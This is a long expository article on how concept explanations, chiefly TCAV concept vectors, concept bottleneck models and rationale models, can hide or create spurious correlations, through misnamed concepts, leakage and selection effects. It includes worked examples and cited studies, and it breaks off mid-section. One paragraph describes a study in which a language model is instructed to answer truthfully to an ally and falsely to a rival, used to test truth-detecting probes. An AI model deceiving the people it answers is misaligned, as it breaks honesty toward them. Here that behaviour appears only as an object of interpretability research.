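# Misleading concept explanations: how explanations hide or create spurious correlations

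## What does a concept explanation claim, and how can it mislead?

A concept explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of input properties that people understand. The properties might be "stripes" or "four legs" for a model that sorts photographs, or "bone spurs" for one that grades knee X-rays. For a model that rates product reviews, the explanation may be a few highlighted words from the review. Researchers turned to such explanations because neural networks compute with pixel values and internal numbers (activations) that mean nothing to most of the people who have to act on the result. A doctor can check "bone spurs" against the X-ray. But the term can mislead, because the doctor will take it in its usual sense, and inside the model it may stand for something else.

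Suppose a classifier labels animal photographs, and the explanation for "zebra" is "stripes". Most users would conclude that the model picks out the animal's coat, but zebras are often photographed on savannah, so a model can label many of them correctly by responding to dry grass. *Best of both worlds* (2021) examines a zebra classifier in which stripes and the presence of an animal counted most, but grassy fields and grassy savannah also pushed the model towards "zebra". The researchers found this because they had included backgrounds in their list of concepts. If they had tested only stripes, legs and colour, the explanation would have omitted the grass. The photographs that define "striped" for an explanation method may also show animals on savannah, so "stripes" can stand partly for grass.

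### Spurious, faithful, plausible

The link between savannah and zebras is a spurious correlation, meaning that it helps prediction on some data but does not reflect the relation the user cares about. Statisticians use the term more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal, whether it arose by chance or because a third variable causes both of the others. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range and the brightness of the night vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious in the strict sense, but night-time light would still predict tides fairly well.

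Machine-learning researchers mostly use looser standards. Very few of the 65 papers that Bell and Wang coded in the first round of their review relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does social harm. Sometimes all of these standards agree, as in a 2018 study of pneumonia detection across three American hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that their model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. No physician would diagnose from the token, it would be useless at a fourth hospital, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. The savannah is a less clear case. A naturalist might reasonably treat habitat as a clue, and the main objection to using it is that it fails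 for a zebra in a zoo. Whether a correlation is acceptable therefore depends on what the user wants the model for, and users can only judge that if the explanation identifies the correlation the model relies on.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping these separate, because an explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate component trained on human-written explanations can produce a sentence for each of the model's decisions. The sentences will read well, but nothing ties them to the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual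 reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who could would already understand the model. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because users make better decisions with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their performance improves, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they ask for a way to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of labelling it faithful or unfaithful.

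### Two camps

Researchers disagree about how to get faithful explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a trained model without changing it. An intrinsic explanation is a working part of the model, designed for that purpose. The intrinsic camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as any black box. The post-hoc camp holds that black boxes can be explained too, even if doing so is hard, and that they will remain more widely applicable. In practice, industry has mostly taken the post-hoc approach. Firms that assess loans or insurance risks usually lack the staff to build a custom interpretable model, so they use an off-the-shelf model and think about explanation later.

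Madsen and colleagues criticise both intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. They argue that intrinsic explanations usually reveal only part of the model. For example, in older text models that use attention, each attention weight shows how much one intermediate representation counts in a sum. But a black-box network has already mixed the words together before the weights apply, so a high weight at a word's position need not mean that the word mattered. Post-hoc methods have also proved unreliable. One popular method, probing, trains a small classifier to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Researchers who tried it on untrained models or randomised data found correlations just as high as on properly trained models. Madsen and colleagues describe a history in which researchers propose methods, many people adopt them and others then debunk them. They worry about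 this because a convincing but false explanation gives people unwarranted confidence in a system.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the same history that "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and that methods described this way should have to pass the same tests as post-hoc methods.

### Three forms

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept vector, a post-hoc explanation for networks that were not designed with concepts in mind. The user supplies pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, sometimes as few as 30 from a search engine. The method then finds a direction in the model's activations, called the concept vector, that separates these pictures from random ones. A further calculation shows how often a small step along the vector would raise the model's score for "zebra". Much of the method's appeal is that the concept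 need not be among the model's labels and the user need not retrain anything. The explanation claims that the model's "zebra" output is sensitive to stripes, but it supports that claim only if the direction really represents stripes. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that calling a vector "striped" assumes that the word completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes.

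A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

label = f(g(x)),

where x is the input, g predicts a list of named concepts, and f predicts the label from that list alone. In their knee X-ray model, g estimates ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and f turns the ten numbers into a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can type in the right value and watch the grade change, a step known as a concept intervention. The price in accuracy was small or nil: on the X-rays the bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network in two of the three training schemes, and on a task with 200 bird species the best of them made errors on 19.9 per cent of pictures against 17.5. The claim here is stronger than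 the concept vector's. The concepts are supposed to be the whole route from picture to label, so that "severe arthritis, because the joint space is narrow" describes the computation itself.

Rationale models do something similar for text:

label = predictor(selector(x) applied to x).

The selector decides whether to keep each word of the text x, and the predictor sees only the kept words, which are called the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, where they call the selector the generator and the predictor the encoder. In their running example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model learns both parts together from the ratings, without any phrases marked as rationales, under a penalty that favours short, unbroken selections.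 On the beer reviews, about 96 per cent of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. Because the predictor never sees the unselected words, many researchers define the rationale as the explanation. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute this step in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, place highlighted words at the concrete end of a scale of abstraction and concepts higher up, since a highlight can only mark words that are in the text. But both can mislead in the same way, because they give users a vocabulary and leave them to infer how the model uses it. A person who sees "delicious" highlighted in a positive review assumes that the model took the word as praise and decided accordingly, when the highlight shows only that the selector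 chose the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, note that one reader may see the highlight as a summary the model made before deciding and another as evidence it gathered afterwards. They add a separate requirement, which they call aligned faithfulness, that what the model does must match what people think it does. The same mismatch can occur in models built from named parts, where a part called "filter" may do something other than filter.

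### Four failures

Lists of problems with concept explanations tend to mix causes and symptoms. For example, *ConceptSMILE* (2026) lists spatial misalignment, entangled concepts, spurious correlation, label leakage and uncertainty, and warns that an explanation can seem semantically plausible even when the model relies on irrelevant evidence. Sorting the failures by where the error arises is useful because a remedy for one may not fix another.

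**The concept's name may stand for a correlated property**, as when "stripes" stands for grass. The grass is then correlated with the concept as well as with the label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) define a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. They trained vectors on pictures that did not contain the concept. Across 148 concepts, these vectors still detected the concept with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for vectors trained in the normal way. Backgrounds are a likely source of such correlations. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) pasted objects onto different backgrounds and measured how well concept representations still located them. For "ballpoint", the result shifted by as much as 32 per cent with the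 type of background.

Such an explanation usually hides a correlation, since the user reads "stripes" and learns nothing about the savannah. It can also create the appearance of one. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which only triangles could be red, then tested which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles". Red scored high because its vector also encoded "triangle". The network probably did not use colour, since it recognised every striped triangle in the test set.

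**The concept carries extra information.** A concept's name may be accurate but incomplete. The value for "bone spurs" does track bone spurs, but it is a number that can hold more information, and training can use it to encode other hints about the arthritis grade. This is usually called leakage. It can also happen when the explanation is a set of selected words. A selector could pick one word for every positive review and two for every negative one, and the predictor would only have to count them. Leakage hides a correlation because the explanation doesn't name the extra information that the predictor uses.

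Leakage can be hard to tell from a misplaced name. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers covered the part of the picture that contained the concept, and bottleneck models still produced values for it. So the values came at least partly from the rest of the picture. The models may have learned the surroundings in place of the concept, in which case the concept's name is misplaced. The experiment doesn't show that the values held additional information about the label, which leakage requires.

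**Selection can create a correlation that is absent from the original data.** *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when a selector picks out part of a text, called the rationale, and a predictor labels the text from that part alone. Positive and negative beer reviews both contain full stops, so a full stop doesn't help predict the rating. But if the selector includes a full stop in the rationale only when the review is positive, a full stop perfectly predicts a positive rating in the texts the predictor sees. In symbols, the pattern T is independent of the label Y in the original data, so P(Y | T) = P(Y), but this equality can fail after conditioning on the selector. Liu and colleagues show an example, which they say they cherry-picked, in which a trained model correctly predicted "positive" from a rationale containing only a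 full stop.

This failure creates a correlation that is absent from the data. It can occur together with leakage, since the full stop also passes the selector's decision to the predictor. Cleaning the dataset would remove the savannah problem but not this one.

**A faithful explanation can still lead its reader to infer a cause that nobody showed.** Koh and colleagues note that changing the value a model predicted for a concept shows how the model's output changes, but not what would happen if the concept changed in the patient. Suppose, as in their example, that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model can legitimately use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting the swelling value can make the prediction more accurate. But a patient who reads "severe, because of swelling" may conclude that reducing the swelling would treat the disease.

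Readers can make a similar leap from the activations to the model's decision. A classifier that reads "stripes" from the activations shows that they contain information about stripes. But *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) warns that the model need not use that information, since researchers train the classifier separately. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) partly blames the tools, arguing that widely used ones blur correlation with causation, both when they describe a model and when people take them to describe the world. In either case, the explanation leads the reader to infer a causal link, and a better concept vector or bottleneck will not correct this if the reader keeps using the method for a causal question it does not answer.

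## Why can a concept vector point to the wrong concept?

A concept vector represents whatever separates the chosen example pictures from the chosen counterexamples, so a vector named "stripes" can partly represent savannah if savannah appears more often in the examples. How much this matters depends on how the method turns pictures into a score.

### From pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues call their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, a user goes through these steps:

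1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and pictures that don't, usually random ones.
2. Run both sets through the trained network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, on the side of the striped pictures.
3. Take each zebra picture and calculate how fast the network's zebra score would rise if its activations moved slightly along the vector.
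4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the zebra score would rise. This share is the TCAV score.

The quantity in step 3 is a directional derivative,

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where a is the list of activations for picture x, h is the zebra score as a function of those activations, and v is the concept vector scaled to length 1. Only the sign of S(x) enters the TCAV score. A score of 1.0 therefore means that a step along the vector helps "zebra" in every zebra picture, though perhaps only by a tiny amount.

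Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random counterexamples each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the vectors match their names. In one check, they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. This is partly reassuring because the vector picked up something about CEOs, but it picked up their clothes. The researchers suggest using such rankings to look for biases in the example pictures.

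Kim and colleagues' most careful check used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom, which was sometimes the wrong word. They trained four networks with different rates of wrong words, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. However, in the examples for the caption concept, they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so nothing else in the picture could accompany the word. Thirty pictures from a search engine are not controlled in this way, so other features may appear alongside the concept.

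### Stripes and savannah

A small calculation shows what can happen without it. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any real network.

Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations, one for stripes and one for savannah, each equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. All the concept examples have stripes and none of the counterexamples do. Savannah appears in 90 per cent of the concept examples and 10 per cent of the counterexamples. The average activations are then (1, 0.9) for the concept examples and (0, 0.1) for the counterexamples. The simplest concept vector is the difference between these averages, (1, 0.8), or (0.78, 0.62) after scaling to length 1.

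Now take a network whose zebra score depends on savannah alone, so that its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture. The derivative along the vector is

0 × 0.78 + 1 × 0.62 = 0.62.

The derivative is positive for every zebra picture, so "stripes" gets a TCAV score of 1.0 from a network that does not use stripes. A network that used only stripes would also get 1.0, so the user could not tell the two networks apart. The score can also be too low. If stripes raised the zebra score by 1 and savannah lowered it by 2, the derivative would be 0.78 − 1.25 = −0.47. "Stripes" would then get a TCAV score of 0, although the network uses stripes as evidence for zebras.

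Many users train a classifier instead of subtracting averages, and this can make matters worse. A linear discriminant is a standard classifier which, when the activations vary independently within each set, divides each difference in averages by the variance within the sets. Suppose the network encodes stripes noisily, with a variance of 0.25, while savannah has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The discriminant is then proportional to

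(1/0.25, 0.8/0.09) = (4, 8.9).

The vector named "stripes" now gives savannah more than twice the weight of stripes. The classifier works well, because in these pictures savannah indicates which set a picture belongs to more reliably than stripes do. If the network encoded stripes with little noise, at a variance of 0.01, the same formula would give (100, 8.9), which points almost entirely toward stripes.

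| Vector for "stripes" | Direction (stripes, savannah) | Derivative for the savannah-only network | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | (0.78, 0.62) | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Discriminant, noisy stripes | (0.41, 0.91) | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Discriminant, clean stripes | (1.00, 0.09) | 0.09 | 1.0 |

Even the nearly pure vector gets 1.0, because the score ignores the size of the derivative. The significance test can reject a meaningless vector, but it won't catch one that consistently represents the wrong concept. Each run draws new random counterexamples but keeps the same striped pictures, so the vector leans towards savannah every time and the score is stable.

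Concept vectors in real networks also lean toward correlated concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator along "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches. In a classifier, this kind of overlap can make a concept the model never used look important if it is correlated with one the model did use. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which favours average-based vectors over classifier-based ones, likewise found that the usual classifier-based vectors can give arbitrary TCAV scores for a model that is insensitive to the concept.

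The obvious precaution is to choose pictures so that savannah is equally common in both sets, which would make the difference of averages in the example (1, 0). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends that people who want a vector for an artefact in their data should usually take all the pictures from one class, because otherwise the vector also picks up the genuine features of the class. But users can only balance factors they have thought of. *Beyond Genre* (2025), which used concept vectors to study bias in music models, carefully balanced its datasets so that the singer's gender and language would not correlate with genre, but it still warns that the vectors may be entangled with factors nobody observed.

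A concept vector can point to the wrong concept when two properties always occur together in the examples used to fit it, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this with language models. A model has access to a secret bit and is instructed to give the true answer to an ally and the opposite answer to a rival. If researchers fit a "truth" vector only on conversations where the prescribed answer is the true one, the labels for "true" and "prescribed" are identical, and so are the two vectors. With a rival, the labels are opposite, so a vector that tracks the prescribed answer scores below chance as a truth detector, even if the activations still encode the true answer. When the fitting data also included conversations with rivals, the vectors separated true from false perfectly at the final layer, where the original vectors had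 scored near zero.

### Why an accurate vector can still be wrong

Users often judge a concept vector by how accurately it separates new pictures with the concept from those without it. This check would be useless in the stripes example, because new pictures from the same source would also pair stripes with savannah. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows the effect in a controlled case where the activations did not contain the concept. A classifier for the concept was right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task. Its accuracy rose as the correlation grew.

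Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for the same problem in ResNet50, a widely used image network. They trained an ordinary vector for "horse" on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without, then collected pictures that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They used these false positives as the "horse" examples for a second vector, which was therefore trained without any pictures of horses. Across 148 concepts, these deliberately wrong vectors were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones. They also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to the ordinary vectors of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

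One reason is that these networks have far more activations than users have pictures. With 50 examples on each side, the classifier separated its training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts. Many different boundaries would have separated them, and which one the user gets depends partly on the optimisation algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the same reason for expecting such classifiers to find spurious correlations. It suggests comparing inputs in which only the concept changes, which leads to tests by intervention.

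Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random scenes. The accuracy of the ordinary vectors fell from 0.829 to 0.551, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of this fall may have occurred because the composites look unlike the photographs the network learned from, but other evidence also suggests that the vectors rely on the background. Images generated to strongly activate the "car" vector contained vegetation and stretches of road. The "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of a picture, possibly to detect sky. When the researchers mapped the evidence for a concept, only about 16 per cent of the positive contributions lay on the object itself.

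The "dog" vector still captured something about dogs, mixed with other things. Moving activations along it raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, while the scores of most other classes rose close to 50 per cent of the time.

Training the vector on outlines of the object, and giving each feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture, produced the best accuracy on random backgrounds, 0.607. However, these vectors were less accurate on ordinary pictures (0.728) and tended to favour textures, such as shiny metal for "car". The method also requires hand-drawn outlines and can't be used for concepts that have no location in the picture. Vectors based on averages, which do better than the discriminant in the noisy version of the stripes example, came last here, with 0.535. The researchers point out that a single counterexample barely changes an average, whereas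 a classifier's boundary can shift to account for it. None of the methods they tried captured a concept fully.

Users may also give too little scrutiny to concepts they choose themselves. When an algorithm discovers directions without labels, researchers have to work out what each one means. A vector trained on pictures of horses already has a name, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias leads people to accept that name.

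### Different pictures, different explanations

If concept vectors depend heavily on the example pictures, two reasonable sets of pictures should give different explanations of the same model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two commonly used probe datasets that each contain thousands of images with labeled objects.

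One method predicts the network's output from the labelled objects. It explained "hockey arena" by the grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" when it used Pascal. Another method names individual neurons. Of the 123 neurons it labelled, 60 got very different names from the two datasets, including one that was "pool table" in ADE20k and "horse" in Pascal.

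Ramaswamy and colleagues compared TCAV vectors learned from ADE20k and Pascal for the 32 concepts that appear in both datasets. Each vector recognised its concept reasonably well in its own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space typically have a similarity close to 0. The researchers suspect that the datasets' different content explains this. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but acknowledge that few datasets have concept labels.

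A low similarity doesn't prove that either vector fails to recognise its concept. A later study, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026), explains why by examining what happens when concept pictures and task pictures differ. It covers models that add a concept bottleneck to an already trained network, which stays fixed. Researchers learn a vector for each concept, often from a separate dataset, and then train a new classifier to predict the label from the concept scores alone.

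Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, with 36 classes, so that they knew the true concepts in every image. In one version, they learned the concept vectors from abstract patterns instead of objects. These vectors identified the right concepts in 98 per cent of cases on the patterns but only 77 per cent on the task images. The final classifier was still right every time. When they replaced it with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, by which something red, striped and square is a red striped square, accuracy fell to 21 per cent. The trained classifier had evidently learned to work with concept scores that did not match their names, and users could not have detected this from its perfect accuracy.

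Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the concept vectors in these models represent the right concepts. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with the same number of random directions on CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs, the models did almost as well. Enough random directions preserve most of the information in the activations, so a classifier can still use it to label the images.

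The source of the labels also matters. Some researchers avoid using a separate dataset by labelling the task images with a vision-language model, which links images and text. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes do little harm. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the vectors still identified the concepts in 98 per cent of cases, because the errors averaged out. Consistent mistakes are more damaging, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water. With labels from one vision-language model, Grounding DINO, the trained classifier solved the task almost perfectly, while the correct rule got 4 per cent, barely above chance. The task images showed artificial shapes, unlike the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on, so it may label ordinary pictures better than this result suggests.

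The vectors learned from randomly wrong labels are also a reason for caution about the comparison between ADE20k and Pascal. Their average cosine similarity to the true concept directions was only 0.02, yet they recognised the concepts almost perfectly. So a vector can detect a concept well even if it points in an unexpected direction. Such a vector would still be a poor choice for TCAV, because TCAV moves the activations along the vector, and the result depends on everything else that changes as they move.

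Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check that needs no concept labels for the task images. A user trains a classifier to tell the concept pictures from the task pictures by their activations. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less the user should trust the concepts. Across the artificial datasets, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors.

### Layers, positions and counterexamples

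TCAV users also have to choose a layer, and Nicolson and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the result. They trained a network on Elements, their set of artificial images in which they control every object's colour, shape and texture. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a negative influence at one layer and a positive influence at another, even though the concept vectors at every layer were more than 93 per cent accurate. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

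Nicolson and colleagues prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats each time the first vector is added to its input. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept, so TCAV scores from different layers measure slightly different things.

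Outright contradictions between layers were uncommon. The researchers scored each pair of concept and class by how well the layers agreed on the direction of the concept's influence, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average score was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the photographs. But 23 per cent of the pairs in Elements and 14 per cent in the photographs scored 0.5 or lower, so a user who tests only one layer risks getting a direction that other layers contradict.

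They also used Elements to vary how often two concepts occurred together. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. The middle case is the one from the previous section, in which "red" got a high TCAV score for striped triangles. The network classified those triangles perfectly, so it probably didn't rely heavily on red, but red could still have added a little to the class score. Nicolson and colleagues also found that vectors for colours often pointed away from one another, so "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

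A concept vector can also encode position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Encoding position deliberately can be useful. For a class that the researchers defined as "striped triangles on the left", the vector for left-hand stripes had a high TCAV score, while the vector for right-hand stripes often had no significant effect. This showed that the network distinguished between the two positions.

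All these problems occurred when Nicolson and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible artefacts (rulers, dark corners and dark borders). With random skin images as counterexamples, the vectors for the clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the researchers instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

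Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support an explanation, even though irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Among the improved vectors, the one for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two have opposite meanings. The researchers think this happened because both vectors had the same counterexamples, so each partly meant "not one of those images". The vectors for the artefacts were more accurate, at 80 to 90 per cent, but the ruler had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another.

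They recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts are similar in the ways one would expect, and plotting which parts of the image a vector draws on. They also warn that a high score may be due to an entangled concept. These checks can reveal a problem, as they did for melanoma, but they depend on the user knowing what to expect. For example, someone who never thought of savannah would have no reason to compare "stripes" with it.

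### Testing more concepts

One way to detect the savannah is to add more concepts to the list. *Best of both worlds* does this by including backgrounds. But a long list has its own problems.

A network may hardly detect some of the concepts used to explain it. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the fittings and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could learn each concept and each class from a network's features, with a maximum score of 100 per cent. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in a popular probe dataset and 37.5 per cent for the scenes that researchers use them to explain. For a set of bird pictures, the median was 2.3 per cent for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9 per cent for species. All five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom"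 were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This may be too strict, because several weak clues together can identify a room more reliably than any one of them. But their result undermines the simple explanation that the network first detects a toilet and then uses it to classify the room as a bathroom.

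People also struggle with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in a picture and then guess which of four classes the model had chosen. When the list grew from 8 concepts to 32, the share of present concepts that participants found fell from 71.7 to 56.8 per cent, and the median time per picture rose from 17 to 46 seconds. They guessed the model's answer correctly 63 to 65 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 60 per cent achieved by people who had seen only example pictures for each class. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, while existing methods use hundreds. The participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

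*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a standard linear estimate becomes more likely to rank an irrelevant concept first as more irrelevant concepts are added. The paper also notes that nobody can estimate a concept's importance with confidence if the concept is missing from the probe dataset or the network barely represents it. Most methods still report an importance score in these cases.

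Their alternative, U-ACE, takes each concept as a text description and uses CLIP, a model that links images and text, to estimate how strongly the concept is present in each picture. It also estimates the error in that value, which is large when the network's activations fit the concept poorly. A Bayesian regression then predicts the network's output from the concepts and pulls the importance of the uncertain ones towards zero. In a simplified setting, the importance of a concept is approximately

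(u · w) / (u · u + λσ²),

where w is the direction the model really uses, u is the average concept vector, σ² is the variance of the vector around that average, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A noisy concept has a large σ² and so a small importance.

This made explanations more stable. When Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison between ADE20k and Pascal, a concept's rank-based importance score shifted by an average of 0.41 with TCAV and 0.19 with U-ACE. In a separate test with a list of 2,020 words, U-ACE placed a known spurious feature among the top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 object classes. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they had only anecdotal evidence on how many of the other top concepts were wrong, and that the method inherits any gaps in what CLIP has learned.

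Stability is also easier to achieve than correctness. Estimates from human concept labels shifted by 0.41 too, so much of the disagreement between the datasets probably comes from their contents rather than from noise in the vectors. Correcting for noise also does not remove a consistent bias. For the "stripes" vector (1, 0.8) and the network that uses only savannah, the formula gives 0.8 / (1.64 + λσ²). Collecting more pictures with the same surplus of savannah would reduce σ², and the importance of "stripes" would settle at about 0.49 when it should be zero.

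## What else passes through a concept bottleneck, and does it matter?

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels during training, so there is no need to search a trained network for a direction that might represent "stripes". This removes some of the doubt about whether the concepts are named correctly, but it doesn't address the leakage of other information through the bottleneck.

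### Training a bottleneck and correcting it

Koh and colleagues train the two parts of the model, g from input to concepts and f from concepts to label, in three ways.

- **Independent training** fits g to the true concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts paired with the true label. f meets g's predictions only when the model goes into use.
- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's mistakes.
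- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

With a small λ, the joint model behaves much like an ordinary network, and with a very large λ, it behaves like a sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knee X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The joint bird model misidentified 19.9 per cent of pictures, against 24.0 per cent for the independent model and 24.3 per cent for the sequential one. Only joint training lets the label influence how g computes the concepts, which helps accuracy but also rewards encoding more information in the concepts than their names suggest.

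Concept interventions are simple for the X-rays, because the radiologist's grade for a concept can replace g's value before f computes the label. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Interventions are harder for the birds, because in the joint and sequential models f receives unbounded scores, and no particular score means "the wing is red". Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of the training scores if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent.

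How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. The independent X-ray model had the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected, since f had learned from true values, but it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. In a joint X-ray model with λ cut to 0.01, supplying the true concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, apparently because f had come to depend on something in the predicted concept values that the true values lack.

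### One bit in a score

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the label that the soft concepts add to the hard ones. A soft concept is a score such as 0.7, and a hard concept is a plain yes or no. In symbols,

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, ĉ the soft concepts, c the hard concepts, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

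Suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both have red wings. The model scores "red wing" at 0.9 for every A and 0.7 for every B. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the concept is present in both, so the hard concept doesn't help distinguish the species, and H(y | c) = 1 bit. The score identifies the species exactly, so H(y | ĉ, c) = 0 and the leakage is one bit. The user reads "red wing: present" for every bird, which is true, while f identifies the species from the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. If the model instead gave 0.9 to 90% of As and 10% of Bs, and 0.7 to the rest, the leakage would still be 0.53 bits.

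Suppose a user sees a score of 0.7 for a bird of species B, sees that the wing is plainly red, and changes the score to 1. Since f has learned that higher scores mean A, it will probably change its label from B, which was correct, to A, even though the user's correction was accurate.

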